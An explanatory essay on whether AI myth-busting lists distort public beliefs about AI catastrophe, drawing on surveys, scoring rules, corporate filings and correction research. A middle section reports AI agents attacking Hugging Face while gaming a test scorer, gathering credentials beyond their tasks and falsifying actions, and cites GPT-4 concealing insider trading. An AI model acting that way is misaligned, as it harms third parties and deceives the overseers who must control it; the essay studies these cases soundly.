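# Does industry myth-busting distort public understanding of AI risk?

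## What is myth-busting about AI risk, and when would it distort?

Myth-busting means publicly calling a widely held belief a myth and correcting it. Health agencies use it against rumours about vaccines, and science educators use it against mistaken claims about the climate. Since at least 2016, organisations with an interest in artificial intelligence (AI) have applied it to fears about AI, including the fear that AI could kill everyone or permanently take control of the future away from people. Unlike a vaccine rumour, that fear concerns something that has not happened, and well-informed people disagree about how likely it is. Calling it a myth could leave readers too sure that the danger is imaginary, and warnings from advocacy groups could leave them too sure that it is coming.

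Direct evidence on either effect is scarce. Researchers have seldom shown people an AI company's myth list and measured whether their beliefs changed. Most findings about corrections come from health, climate and politics, where existing evidence can usually settle the disputed claim.

### The format and its users

In the myth-and-fact format, a text states a claim, labels it a myth, and answers it with a statement labelled "fact", "reality" or "truth". *"It's Going to Kill Us!" and Other Myths About the Future* (Atkinson, 2016) is an example. Robert Atkinson is the founder and president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a US think tank. His fifth myth is "Smart Machines Will Take Over and Potentially Exterminate the Human Race". Under the label "Reality", he replies that people will be "lucky if smart machines become smart enough to make us a sandwich". His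 reasons include that chips are gaining speed more slowly than before, and that people would never build human-level machines unless those machines were largely safe. ITIF's stated reason for the report, given on its web page, is that myths left unchecked could stir up fears that hold the technology back, when policymakers ought to be speeding it up.

Companies write such lists too. Algolia's *Debunking the most common AI myths* puts "AI will take over the world" ninth out of ten. Algolia sells website search, and it ends by telling readers that feeling comfortable with AI is a first step towards better search. Company lists often leave out catastrophe. Adebayo's *6 Myths We Got Wrong About AI (And What's the Reality)*, written for the marketing-software firm HubSpot, has no entry on it, and Oracle's *Turning AI Myths into Enterprise Gold* uses the format to caution executives who expect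 AI to transform their business overnight. Trade groups mostly use the format to argue about legislation. TechNet's *Get the Facts* pairs "Fiction" with "Fact" to defend a federal AI standard that would override state laws, and American Innovators Network's *A Federal Pause on State AI Regulation Is the Pro-Innovation Path Forward* does much the same for a pause on those laws.

Groups outside industry use the format too. The Consumer Federation of America uses "FACT" labels to argue that most state AI bills are narrow or lack substance. *Debunking AI Myths* (2026), from Integreat, a research group that spans several Norwegian universities, lists as its first myth that AI will take over the world. In response, a doctoral researcher flatly denies that today's kind of system will cause extinction. AI Myths, the website that published *Superintelligence is coming soon*, accepts that present-day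 AI is dangerous but lists superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, as a misconception.

Advocacy groups publish myth-busting too. *The Top Myths About Advanced AI*, from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, lists as myths both the claim that we know superhuman AI will arrive this century and the claim that we know it won't. This is a clever use of the format because it rejects only the certainty in each claim and leaves the forecast open.

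Reassurance here means a message meant to lower concern about AI, and alarm means one meant to raise it, whoever the writer is. Calling a message alarm does not imply that it is wrong. The institute's page contains both, since it plays down evil robots and emphasizes competent machines with the wrong goals. Many of the writers also have a conflict of interest, meaning a stake in what their audience believes, whether or not the belief is true. Algolia has one because nervous customers may not buy, and so does an advocacy group that depends on public concern for its influence.

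### What an AI catastrophe is, and why its probability stays open

Here, an AI catastrophe means human extinction, or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human control, caused by AI. This wording closely follows a question from a 2023 survey of AI researchers, reprinted in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives a usable definition of loss of control: advanced AI systems come to operate outside human control, with "no clear path to regaining control".

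*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) describes two routes to such an outcome. The first is accident or misuse, such as a small group using AI to design a lethal pathogen. The second, more prominent in the literature, starts with the AI's own goals. Designers find it hard to specify exactly what they want. Whatever goal a system ends up with, staying switched on and gathering resources will help it reach that goal, so it may resist correction. If it has become far more capable than people, they may be unable to stop it. Each step is open to dispute, which is one reason estimates of how likely the whole chain is differ so much.

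Loose vocabulary makes the disagreement look even messier. Swoboda and colleagues complain that writers on both sides use "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" interchangeably, and they would reserve "existential" for extinction. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) adds that many experts give no date with their estimates. A survey in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) defines a catastrophe as any event in which more than 10% of people die within five years. Humanity could survive such an event, so a forecast of one is not a forecast of AI catastrophe as defined above.

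Even after the terms are defined, the probability remains a contested forecast, meaning a claim about the future that informed people disagree on and present evidence cannot settle. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that abilities that could undermine human control have improved in testing, but that the evidence is still too weak to tell whether and how today's capabilities would scale up to a loss of control.

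In spring 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, tested whether more discussion would settle the disagreement about AI risk. The institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes eight weeks of reading and debate between eleven people worried about AI and eleven sceptics, most of them "superforecasters" with strong records of prediction. The worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain the gap. The participants also looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and change minds, but one of the best they found would be expected to close only about a twentieth of the gap. The institute chose these 22 people because they disagreed, so how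 little the gap shrank is more informative than its size, which doesn't measure disagreement among experts at large.

Track records have not helped much either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews a 2022 tournament in which 169 experts and superforecasters answered questions about threats to humanity. Both groups underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters by more, which worried experts can cite in their favor. But across the 38 questions with known answers, which also covered climate technology and weapons, participants' accuracy had almost no correlation with their estimates of the long-term risks.

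### Three things a message can change

A message about AI catastrophe may change the probability a reader gives for catastrophe, their confidence in that probability, or their picture of what experts think. Two people can both say 5%, but one means "somewhere between 1% and 20%, and I'd revise it tomorrow", while the other won't consider a different figure. A reader's picture of expert opinion may shift, for example, from "the field is split" to "only cranks worry about this". A study that records only the probability will miss the effect of a message that makes readers more certain of their estimate without changing it.

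The median expert forecast doesn't show how uncertain each expert is or how much experts disagree. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) asked experts for forecasts on many questions about AI progress, and found that individual uncertainty and disagreement between experts each accounted for roughly half of the variation.

Even specialists can easily confuse a forecast of opinion with a probability. The panel had predicted what share of its members would, in 2030, pick a "rapid" scenario as the closest match to reality, and the average answer was 23%. According to a comment under Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025), the report had presented this figure as the probability of the scenario, and the institute reworded it after critics objected. The share of experts who will choose a scenario is different from the likelihood of that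 scenario, and a newspaper reader is unlikely to notice the difference if the source presents one as the other.

### Distortion when nobody knows the answer

Calibration is the match between how confident people are and how often they are right. When a well-calibrated weather forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, it rains about 70% of the time. Anyone can check this against the forecaster's record over many days. An AI catastrophe would happen once or never, so no such record can exist, and a study of messages about it needs another standard.

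Distortion here means a change in belief or confidence that the evidence in the message does not justify. It can occur even when the new belief is more accurate. Suppose someone puts the chance at 50%, laughs at the line about the sandwich and drops to 5%. The new estimate may well be closer to the truth, but the joke still distorted their belief because it gave them no reason to change it, and an equally good joke from the other side could change it back.

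Psychologists have named several ways this might happen. A backfire effect occurs when a correction leaves people more convinced of the false claim than they would have been without it. The illusory truth effect is the tendency to judge a statement truer if one has seen it before, which is a worry for any format that has to repeat a myth to deny it. Spillover occurs when a message changes beliefs it did not address, as when an entry about killer robots makes a reader doubt that AI could help anyone build a weapon. Inoculation is a deliberate technique that exposes people to a weakened argument together with its rebuttal, so that they resist the argument later. This protects people against a plain falsehood, but when the claim is a contested forecast, it could also make them resist good evidence.

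Three tests make distortion measurable without knowledge of the outcome.

The evidence test is whether belief moves with the strength of the evidence. According to probability theory, evidence should multiply a person's odds of catastrophe by how much more likely that evidence would be if a catastrophe were coming than if it were not. A reader who puts the chance of catastrophe at 5% has odds of 1 to 19. They would need evidence 19 times likelier if a catastrophe were coming to reach 50%, and evidence about 53 times likelier if it were not to fall to 0.1%. Falling to exactly zero would take evidence that could not occur at all if a catastrophe were coming. Very little that fits in a myth-list entry or a campaign video is that strong. An experimenter can run the test by giving one group a message with good evidence and another group the same message with weak evidence or none. If both groups'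 beliefs move equally far, something other than the evidence is moving them.

The spread test measures whether the reader learns the true range of expert opinion. An experimenter can have readers guess how experts would answer a survey, then compare the guesses with the real answers. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found two clusters, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and one that sees it as an uncontrollable agent. About 43% agreed that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI, while 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about such risks. Only a tenth of those invited replied, so the percentages are rough, but a reader who concludes that all experts dismiss the danger, or that all expect it, has missed the disagreement that the survey shows fairly clearly.

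The confidence test is whether readers' confidence stays in proportion to the evidence. A message with no new information about the risk should not narrow the range of estimates readers find plausible, even if their central guess stays the same. Labels are an obvious feature that could narrow it, because "myth" and "fact" imply that a matter is settled, as does "inevitable" on the other side of the debate.

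### Which error is worse?

A short calculation can compare the total damage done by a flat denial with that done by a strong warning, but the result depends on a choice that is easy to overlook.

Let p be the true chance of a catastrophe and q the probability a person states. The Brier score, a standard penalty for forecasts, is the squared difference between q and the outcome, which is 1 if the catastrophe happens and 0 if it does not. The expected penalty is p(1−q)² + (1−p)q², which equals p(1−p) + (q−p)². Nobody can avoid the first term, not even a person who knows p exactly. The second term is the extra penalty for being wrong about p.

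If the true chance p is 5%, the median answer in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, a person who says 0% gets an extra penalty of 0.0025, and a person who says 50% gets an extra penalty of 0.2025, or 81 times as much. On this score, saying 0% does better than saying 50% whenever the true chance is below 25%.

The logarithmic score gives a different ranking. Its penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the person gave to what happened. Someone who said 0% would receive an infinite penalty if the catastrophe happened, so even a 5% chance of catastrophe makes their expected penalty infinite. For someone who said 50%, the expected extra penalty is p ln(p/q) + (1−p) ln((1−p)/(1−q)), where p is the 5% chance and q is the stated 50%. This is about 0.49 nats (the unit for natural logarithms).

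| Stated probability, when the true chance is 5% | Extra Brier penalty | Extra logarithmic penalty (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.0025 | infinite |
| one in a million | 0.0025 | 0.49 |
| 0.1% | 0.0024 | 0.15 |
| 5% | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | 0.0225 | 0.09 |
| 50% | 0.2025 | 0.49 |

The infinity applies only to a literal zero, and many people who tick "0%" on a questionnaire presumably mean "too small to bother with". But the row below it shows that the two scores also disagree about answers above zero. Someone who says one in a million does about as badly on the logarithmic score as someone who says 50%, while the Brier score is almost the same for one in a million as for one in twenty.

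Under both squared error and the logarithmic score, people minimise their expected penalty by stating what they really believe, so there is no mathematical reason to prefer either. They differ in how heavily they penalise someone for ruling out something that then happens. The penalty is limited under squared error and infinite under the logarithmic score, so a researcher who uses only one of them has already decided how severely to treat flat denial.

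## What do industry myth lists say, and are the myths false?

Few entries in industry myth lists concern catastrophe. The 2016 ITIF report and the lists by Algolia and HubSpot's Adebayo contain 21 entries in total, and only two are about machines taking over or killing everyone.

| Subject of the entry | ITIF | Algolia | HubSpot | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Jobs and creative work | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
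| Bias | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Privacy and loss of human skills | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Limits of the product | 0 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| The difference between AI and machine learning | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Cost, ease of use and whether a business needs AI | 0 | 3 | 2 | 5 |

The largest group of myths concerns doubts a hesitant customer might have, which fits Algolia's explanation that myths "create barriers to adoption". But three lists are too few to represent the genre, and no systematic content analysis of AI myth lists seems to be available.

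About nine of the 21 claims are false on present evidence. For example, AI and machine learning are not the same thing, because machine learning is one branch of AI. Small firms can afford AI tools. AI systems do make mistakes, and Adebayo adds that they can lie. He cites a simulation in which Apollo Research, a group that tests AI for deception, caught a version of GPT-4 trading on inside information and then covering it up. Researchers who fear a loss of control cite similar results, but Adebayo uses this one only to support an entry about reliability.

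Another seven claims are contested forecasts. Three concern jobs, two concern catastrophe, and the other two predict that AI will destroy privacy or make people stupid. Some are worded in a way that makes them easy to refute. Adebayo rejects the claim that AI will replace *all* jobs, and quotes an executive who denies that it will displace workers "virtually overnight". Neither point rebuts the forecast that AI will eliminate a fifth of jobs over ten years.

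Three entries depend on definitions or values. For example, whether AI can "think like humans" depends on what counts as thinking, and Adebayo's answer on creativity assumes that creativity requires emotion.

The last two claims, both about bias, are largely true, and the writers concede this. Algolia calls "AI is biased" a myth, then explains that a recruitment tool trained on biased hiring records will probably repeat the bias. Atkinson accepts that people can use AI unethically, but replies that AI will be less biased than human decision-makers in most cases. That may well be right, but a less biased system can still be biased.

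### The extinction entry, line by line

Atkinson's one-paragraph entry on extinction is a useful example because he gives reasons. The claim he labels a myth includes the word "potentially", so calling it a myth denies even the possibility of extermination. His "Reality" line, the joke about the sandwich, is itself an undated forecast of what machines will be able to do.

He then gives the film version of the opposing case, in which machines become superintelligent and "decide they are better off without humans". The argument that Swoboda and colleagues describe doesn't depend on machines making that decision, only on their having a badly specified goal. A July 2016 version of the list, HuffPost's *5 Myths About The Future Of Artificial Intelligence*, comes closer to engaging with an opponent. It names the philosopher Nick Bostrom and quotes his image of a future like "a Disneyland without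 children". But it then gives the same reply as the ITIF summary and leaves out Bostrom's reasons for expecting that future.

Atkinson then calls it a "sad commentary" that a technophobic public takes such science fiction seriously. This remark is about the people who hold the belief and has no bearing on whether they are right.

Atkinson cites a slowdown in chips and argues that progress in AI "outside of deep learning is relatively modest". That claim excludes deep learning, the training of large artificial neural networks on data, which produced most of the advances that followed. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a study of how large companies respond to AI risks, cites an estimate that the length of tasks AI agents can complete alone has doubled about every seven months since 2019. Over seven years, that compounds to roughly a four-thousandfold increase.

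Atkinson also argues that machines and human minds are completely different systems, so a machine with humanity's intellectual capacity is highly unlikely. But we can't infer from a difference in construction which system can do more. The one expert he quotes is Rodney Brooks, an MIT roboticist who also gave him input on the report. Brooks thinks people grossly overestimate what machines can do now and will do in "the next few decades". He builds robots, so his opinion is a serious one, and those decades aren't over yet, but other experts disagree with him.

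Atkinson's final reason is that people would build human-level machines only if they were largely safe. His argument depends most on this reason, because he means it to hold even if he is wrong about capability. It assumes that developers can tell in advance whether a system is safe, and that every one of them would stop if it wasn't. He supports it by comparing AI with other technologies in the marketplace.

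In the paragraph, human-level machines are "unlikely", an equal to human intellect is "highly unlikely", and anything people build will be "largely" safe. At most, these hedged claims make a case that catastrophe is improbable. The label "myth" and the joke imply much more, which is the kind of mismatch the confidence test is meant to detect. Atkinson recommends "addressing risks if and when they arise", which is sensible for harms that people can repair, but an AI catastrophe is permanent by definition. To his credit, he also asks for more research on making AI safer.

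Algolia's four-sentence entry on AI taking over the world gives two reasons for calling this a myth. The first is that today's AI is specialised and far from the general intelligence that global dominance would require, but the worry is about future AI. The second is that rules such as the EU AI Act aim to prevent harmful consequences. Regulation could lower the risk, but a law against a harm does not show that the harm is imaginary.

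Some reassuring pieces dismiss warnings of extinction without arguing against them. *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, introduces people who give such warnings with the line "The question is not whether they are right, since they are not". The commentary does list predicted disasters that never came, including the population bomb and peak oil. That record is a fair reason to be wary of people who predict disaster in general, but it is weaker evidence about extinction, because nobody would be alive to record a prediction of extinction that came true.

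### Who pays for the list

ITIF's *Our Supporters* lists the organisations and people that gave the think tank more than $10,000 in the past fiscal year. They include Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft and NVIDIA, all of which stand to gain from faster adoption of AI. Because the list covers only the past fiscal year, it doesn't show who paid for the 2016 report. It also includes Anthropic, an AI company whose leaders publicly warn that AI could cause a catastrophe, so the donors don't share a single view of the risk.

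The conflict of interest is a reason to check ITIF's arguments closely, but the faults above would be faults no matter who funded the work. The think tank has continued to publish lists of myths. Its *New book debunks 40 myths about privacy, jobs, AI* (2024) announces a book in which Atkinson and David Moschella aim to restore the West's "faith in technological progress".

### Shovels, tractors and the Hugging Face incident

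Atkinson's broadest claim in the 2016 report is that AI systems "are no different than shovels or tractors", because they are tools in the service of humans. Algolia's entry on human-like thinking similarly describes AI's capabilities as "confined to the realm of what it's been programmed to do". An AI system starting a project that nobody gave it would be evidence against both claims.

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into practice software, and it meant each agent to work in isolation. METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, a safety group, sent three people to OpenAI to study the records. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged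 more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. The investigators found that agents recognised the attack as outside their assigned tasks and joined in anyway.

The agents were trying to cheat on a test. A flaw in the test had made many of their tasks impossible, and they looked for ways to make the automatic scorer pass them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes attempts to look up solutions online as a main cause, whereas METR thinks the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked. The scorer didn't run the check they were trying to defeat, so the effort gained them nothing.

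The 2016 claim that AI systems are "no different than shovels" is false as a description of how they behave. OpenAI itself wrote of "dangerous actions that no human directed". A tractor with a stuck throttle also does things its driver never asked for, but when it runs into a fence, it doesn't search for a gate or get directions to one from other tractors. One can still call AI systems "tools" to mean that people remain responsible for them.

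The incident also weakens the premise that people would never build unsafe machines. Atkinson was reasoning from products on the market, which customers and regulators can refuse. But the model behind most of the attack was an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and it ran with fewer safeguards than the company's public products. The damage happened during testing, before any customer could refuse the model.

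The argument that an AI's own goals could lead to catastrophe has several steps, and the incident supports some of them better than others. OpenAI wanted to measure hacking skill, but the agents set out to fool the scorer, so specifying a goal did prove hard. The agents also gathered passwords and access that would be useful for almost any purpose, much as the argument predicts. The evidence on resistance to correction is mixed. METR found that about 7% of the agent records it examined contained falsified actions, most of them apparently small tests. The reasoning METR saw behind these actions was about deceiving the scorer and showed no sign of a plan to deceive people.

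The last step, in which people can no longer stop the machines, did not happen. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access, and OpenAI shut down the tests. But control came late. OpenAI's security alert fired on July 19, about a week after the main attack. In May, one of its teams had noticed agents using an unauthorised message board, but the people who handled the security response in July did not learn of its significance.

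METR's investigation also left out the two questions that matter most for a forecast of catastrophe: whether agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether the incident was part of a broader pattern. Under the evidence test, the answers can change a forecast a lot. Suppose a reader starts with a 5% estimate of catastrophe. If they judge such an incident twice as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that isn't, their estimate should rise to about 9.5%. If they judge it twenty times as likely, their estimate should rise to about 51%. No one has measured this ratio, and sensible people will choose different values, but METR's findings can't justify one large enough to make the incident proof that catastrophe is coming. Keeping the estimate at exactly 5% would mean assuming that the incident was equally likely in either world.

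### The campaigns of 2026

Far more money went into reassuring people about data centres than into myth lists about extinction. *The propaganda campaign to convince you to love data centers* (Ecarma, 2026) describes Build American AI, a political nonprofit that has reported $50 million in cash reserves and does not have to name its donors. It is in the same network as Leading the Future, a super PAC (a US campaign group that can raise unlimited sums) that has taken in $75.1 million since August 2025. The network's backers include OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and Palantir's co-founder Joe Lonsdale.

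Build American AI's messages resemble a myth list. One post begins "Data centers are not evil," then describes them as providers of jobs and services. In other ads, the group promises that AI will empower workers, calls for one national approach instead of varying state rules, or insists that America must lead the AI race. It has also blamed foreign adversaries for what it calls "data center panic". Several of the claims can be fact-checked. The group wrote that the jobs of people who build this infrastructure "are not temporary", but Ecarma cites research finding that most jobs data centres directly create are temporary construction work, and that even large sites typically need fewer than 200 permanent staff.

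Ecarma, a critic with every reason to quote the most outrageous material, describes no ad about extinction or loss of control. That account doesn't cover every ad, but it suggests that the campaign doesn't address catastrophic risk. The same is true of a television commercial in North Carolina, which SEJ's *The Data Center Industry’s PR Blitz Is Backfiring* (2026) describes, summarising a report by Inside Climate News. The commercial told viewers that data centres pay their own energy costs so that families don't have to, and the group that ran it did not disclose its industry backer. One resident correctly guessed the source from the content.

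The choice of subject makes commercial sense. Wilkins (2026), in *Panicking Tech Execs Try to Pivot Message on AI Data Centers*, reports that local opposition threatened about $130 billion of projects in the first quarter of 2026, and that executives have been looking for more hopeful things to say. Neighbours who object to power bills can block a data centre, so companies have an urgent reason to answer them, whereas fear of extinction has had no comparable effect on construction.

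Election ads were even further from the subject. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) analysed more than 300 online video campaigns for and against congressional candidates. One ad praised a Utah Democrat for having "fought back against MAGA", President Trump's political movement, and another promoted a Texas Republican as a "MAGA warrior". Neither slogan mentions AI. Koltai's work is the closest to a systematic study of industry messages, but it covers candidate ads, so it can't replace a study of myth lists.

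Groups that want stricter rules also spend money. In July 2026, Public First Action announced a $15 million project to build support for AI safeguards among Republicans and conservatives (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*). Comparing this one project's budget with the whole industry network's would exaggerate the gap in spending between the two sides.

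### What companies acknowledge in formal documents

Companies have a reason to be candid in annual reports and stock-market filings, because investors can sue over omissions. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2025) searched more than 30,000 annual filings to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The share of companies that mentioned AI as a risk rose from 4% in 2020 filings to 43% in 2024 filings. The researchers then closely read the AI passages from 50 companies, including ten of the largest US technology firms. Legal and competitive risks dominated, and none of the 50 companies mentioned dangerous capabilities, meaning abilities that could let an AI system cause mass harm.

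Saeri and colleagues looked at a wider range of documents from 200 of the world's largest companies in early 2026. They used a language model to classify passages by 24 kinds of AI risk, and people reviewed the results. Of the 100 largest companies, 32 acknowledged no AI risk, and four acknowledged dangerous capabilities. Thirteen of the 100 develop general-purpose AI. Eleven of these acknowledged discrimination, but only two acknowledged misalignment, meaning AI that acts against the goals or values of its designers or users.

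These figures are hard to reconcile with the myth lists on bias. Algolia presents biased AI as a misconception, while most of the large companies that build general-purpose models treat discrimination as a real risk in their own documents. Companies mostly say nothing about catastrophe, which is weaker than denying the risk. In US filings, companies are asked to disclose risks that matter to them and their investors, and a disaster that killed everyone falls outside that usual scope. A company may also privately recognise a risk without disclosing it.

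Saeri and colleagues compared the disclosures with the judgements of 272 AI risk experts and found no clear relationship between how severe the experts thought a risk was and how often companies acknowledged it (correlation −0.16, 95% interval −0.54 to 0.28). So a reader who learned about AI from corporate reports would get a fair idea of discrimination and fraud but learn almost nothing about the risks experts rank highest. The sample omits several developers of the most capable systems because it includes only companies listed on a stock exchange.

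### Myth lists from people who are worried

Writers who want more concern about AI could make the opposite mistake to Atkinson's by treating doubt about a future danger as a proven error. The Future of Life Institute mostly avoids this mistake on timing because it rejects certainty in both directions.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell took a different approach in "Of Myths and Moonshine", a 2014 reply to an essay that called AI itself a myth. Russell recalled that in 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from atoms as "moonshine", and that Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction within a day. This is a good reply to anyone who says a technology can never arrive, and Russell made it without calling slower forecasts myths. But it doesn't show how likely a technology is to arrive, because he picked a famous case in which the sceptic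 was wrong, and confident dismissals that turned out to be right seldom become famous.

At one point in UniSC's *Safety at risk as people cling to five comforting AI myths*, written during the Paris AI summit of February 2025, Paul Salmon, an Australian professor of human factors, states a contested forecast as fact. The first myth he addresses is that artificial general intelligence (AI that could match and eventually surpass people across most tasks) belongs to science fiction. He acknowledges that "it is not certain it will ever be developed", but a few sentences later he writes, "It will eventually be with us, and likely sooner than we think."

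His other four entries are easier to defend. Present-day AI already causes documented harm, as he says, and his warning that existing systems can deceive, collude and hack looks more credible after July 2026 than when he wrote it. His last two entries, that regulation alone won't make AI safe and that safety depends on people and organisations as well as machines, are views about policy. He is more careful than Atkinson about catastrophe, noting only a concern that advanced AI "could pose a threat to human existence".

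## Does the myth-and-fact format work or backfire?

Atkinson wants less concern about AI and Salmon wants more, but both write as if calling a claim a myth will make readers believe it less. For more than a decade, prominent psychologists warned that it could make readers believe the claim more. If they were right, a myth list that mentions human extinction could leave readers more convinced that it is coming. Most later experiments have contradicted them. Those experiments tested claims about vaccines, the climate, news and trivia, but none about AI catastrophe, so applying their results to industry myth lists is an inference from other fields.

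### How the fear of backfire arose

*Making the truth stick & the myths fade* (Schwarz, Newman and Leach, 2016) describes a 2005 study in which the psychologist Ian Skurnik, Norbert Schwarz and two colleagues showed people statements about health and told them which were true and which were false. Immediately afterwards, participants could tell the true statements from the false ones. Three days later, they were more likely to think any statement they had seen was true. People told three times that a statement was false accepted it more often than people told once.

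Ecker, Lewandowsky and Chadwick (2020), in *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?*, report that the extra warnings in the 2005 study did harm only among older adults, and only after the three-day delay. The study also had no group that never saw the statements. It could therefore show that three warnings worked worse than one, but not that a warning was worse than saying nothing, which a backfire effect requires.

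Skurnik, Yoon and Schwarz gave undergraduates a US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) flyer listing myths and facts about flu. After 30 minutes, the students remembered some of the myths as facts. They were also less willing to get a flu vaccination than students who had read nothing about flu. Schwarz and three colleagues described the result in a 2007 review, and it became the standard example of a correction that backfires. But Skurnik's team never published the study, so other researchers have little information with which to judge it.

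The advice that followed was to state the facts and leave out the myth. *The Debunking Handbook* (2011), by John Cook and Stephan Lewandowsky, was among the guides that warned communicators against repeating myths.

Some of the best evidence for backfire comes from an experiment that Pluviano and colleagues published in 2017, with 120 participants from Italy and the UK. *Correcting vaccine misinformation* (Ecker, Sharkey and Swire-Thompson, 2023) describes the experiment. One group read vaccine myths, each paired with a fact. The others saw an infographic about risks, photographs of sick children, or unrelated tips on health care. A week later, the myths-and-facts group believed more strongly than the tips group that vaccines have serious side effects and cause autism, and they were less willing to vaccinate. Pluviano's team found stronger false beliefs again in 2019, among 60 parents. However,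 the photographs of sick children also backfired in the first experiment, and they were not a list of myths, so repeating myths can't be the whole explanation.

### Familiarity and the forgotten label

The usual explanation for backfire depends on the difference between familiarity and recollection. Familiarity is the quick, automatic sense of having seen or heard something before. Recollection is slower and brings back details, such as who made a claim and whether they called it false. Recollection fades faster than familiarity.

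Suppose someone reads "AI will exterminate the human race" under the label "myth". When they see the sentence again weeks later, it feels familiar, but they no longer remember the label. People tend to treat familiar statements as true, partly because such statements are easy to process and partly because a claim they hear often seems to have many supporters. In one experiment that Schwarz and colleagues describe, hearing one person give an opinion three times was almost as influential as hearing it from three people. On this account, the only lasting effect of a correction could be to expose people to the claim once more.

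If this explanation is right, backfire should be most likely after a long delay, among older people, or when the correction is a label with no explanation, the claim is new to the reader, or the reader is distracted. Researchers then designed experiments around these conditions.

### Tests under conditions that favour backfire

Swire, Ecker and Lewandowsky (2017) corrected real-world myths for young and older adults, using either brief or detailed explanations. Participants encountered each myth three times, which should have made it very familiar, and were tested between a few minutes and three weeks later. In every condition, people believed the myths less than they had before the correction, even older adults who had read only a brief explanation and were tested after three weeks. Familiarity still seemed to make corrections less durable, because over a week, confirming a true claim changed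 beliefs more lastingly than correcting a false one.

Cameron and colleagues (2013) retested the flu flyer. They measured readers' knowledge beforehand and again a week afterward, and compared the flyer with other versions, including one that gave only facts. All the versions reduced misconceptions. The myths-and-facts flyer did best and the facts-only version did worst, the reverse of what you would expect from the handbook's advice.

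In 2020, Ecker and colleagues ran three online experiments, with 1,718 participants in total, using claims that readers had probably never seen. Some of the claims were true (the national animal of Scotland is the unicorn) and others were false. A fictional fact-checker repeated each claim and marked it TRUE or FALSE without explanation. The researchers then measured belief with indirect questions, so that the test would not repeat the claim. On a 0 to 10 scale, higher scores meant that participants' reasoning was more in line with the false claims.

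In the first experiment, people who had seen only the corrections scored 5.40 on indirect questions a week later, against 5.06 for people who had never seen the claims. This backfire effect was small but statistically significant. It did not appear when the researchers asked directly about belief (4.39 against 4.38), and neither later experiment reproduced it. In the second, larger experiment, the scores were 4.99 and 5.01. In the third, the corrections worked, and people who had seen them scored 4.74, against 5.11 for people who had not. Another group memorised complicated dot patterns while reading the corrections and scored 5.08, so even distraction did not produce backfire. Taken together, the indirect answers were about nine times more likely if the corrections had no effect after a week than if they had one.

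Ecker and colleagues concluded that the advice never to repeat a myth was "unwarranted". Lewandowsky, one of the three authors, was rejecting advice from his own handbook. The three still recommend against repeating a myth more often than is needed to correct it.

Three years later, Ecker, Sharkey and Swire-Thompson repeated Pluviano's experiment with the same materials and 380 people in the UK. They measured each outcome with seven questions, because a single question gives noisy answers, and added a group that saw the ten myths labelled as myths but no facts. If familiarity causes backfire, the effect should have been clearest in that group.

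No group ended up more misinformed than the control group. This held for parents and for the third of participants with the strongest doubts about vaccines. Immediately after reading, the myths-and-facts group was less worried about side effects than the control group and believed less in a link with autism. A week later, the differences were in the same direction but no longer statistically significant once the researchers allowed for the number of comparisons. The list did not measurably change participants' willingness to vaccinate.

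The experiment also shows why an anecdote about someone who believes a myth more strongly after reading a correction is weak evidence that corrections backfire. Straight after reading, about 5% of the myths-and-facts group had stronger concerns about vaccines than before, compared with 20% of the control group, which had read only general tips on health care. People's answers vary from one questionnaire to the next, and without a control group, this variation can look like backfire.

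### Does it matter whether the myth or the fact comes first?

Once backfire looked unlikely, researchers still disagreed about how to present the myth and the fact. Some recommend putting the myth first, so that readers notice its conflict with the correction and read the fact last. Others would start with the fact so that it frames what follows, or leave the myth out. *Correction format has a limited role when debunking misinformation* (Swire-Thompson, Cook and colleagues, 2021) compared these formats in four experiments.

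| Participants | Topic | Time of test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 588 US adults | Climate | Straight after reading | No difference in overall climate beliefs between myth-first, fact-first and fact-only |
| 1,002 students on an online course | Climate | At the end of a six-week course | Knowledge rose from 4.31 to 4.56 out of 5, whichever came first |
| 99 online workers | Alcohol, animals, the brain, hypnotism, flu | Straight after reading | Every format lowered belief in the myths, with no reliable difference between formats |
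| 197 undergraduates | Same as the online workers | One or three weeks later | Every format lowered belief in the myths, and myth-first did better than fact-first |

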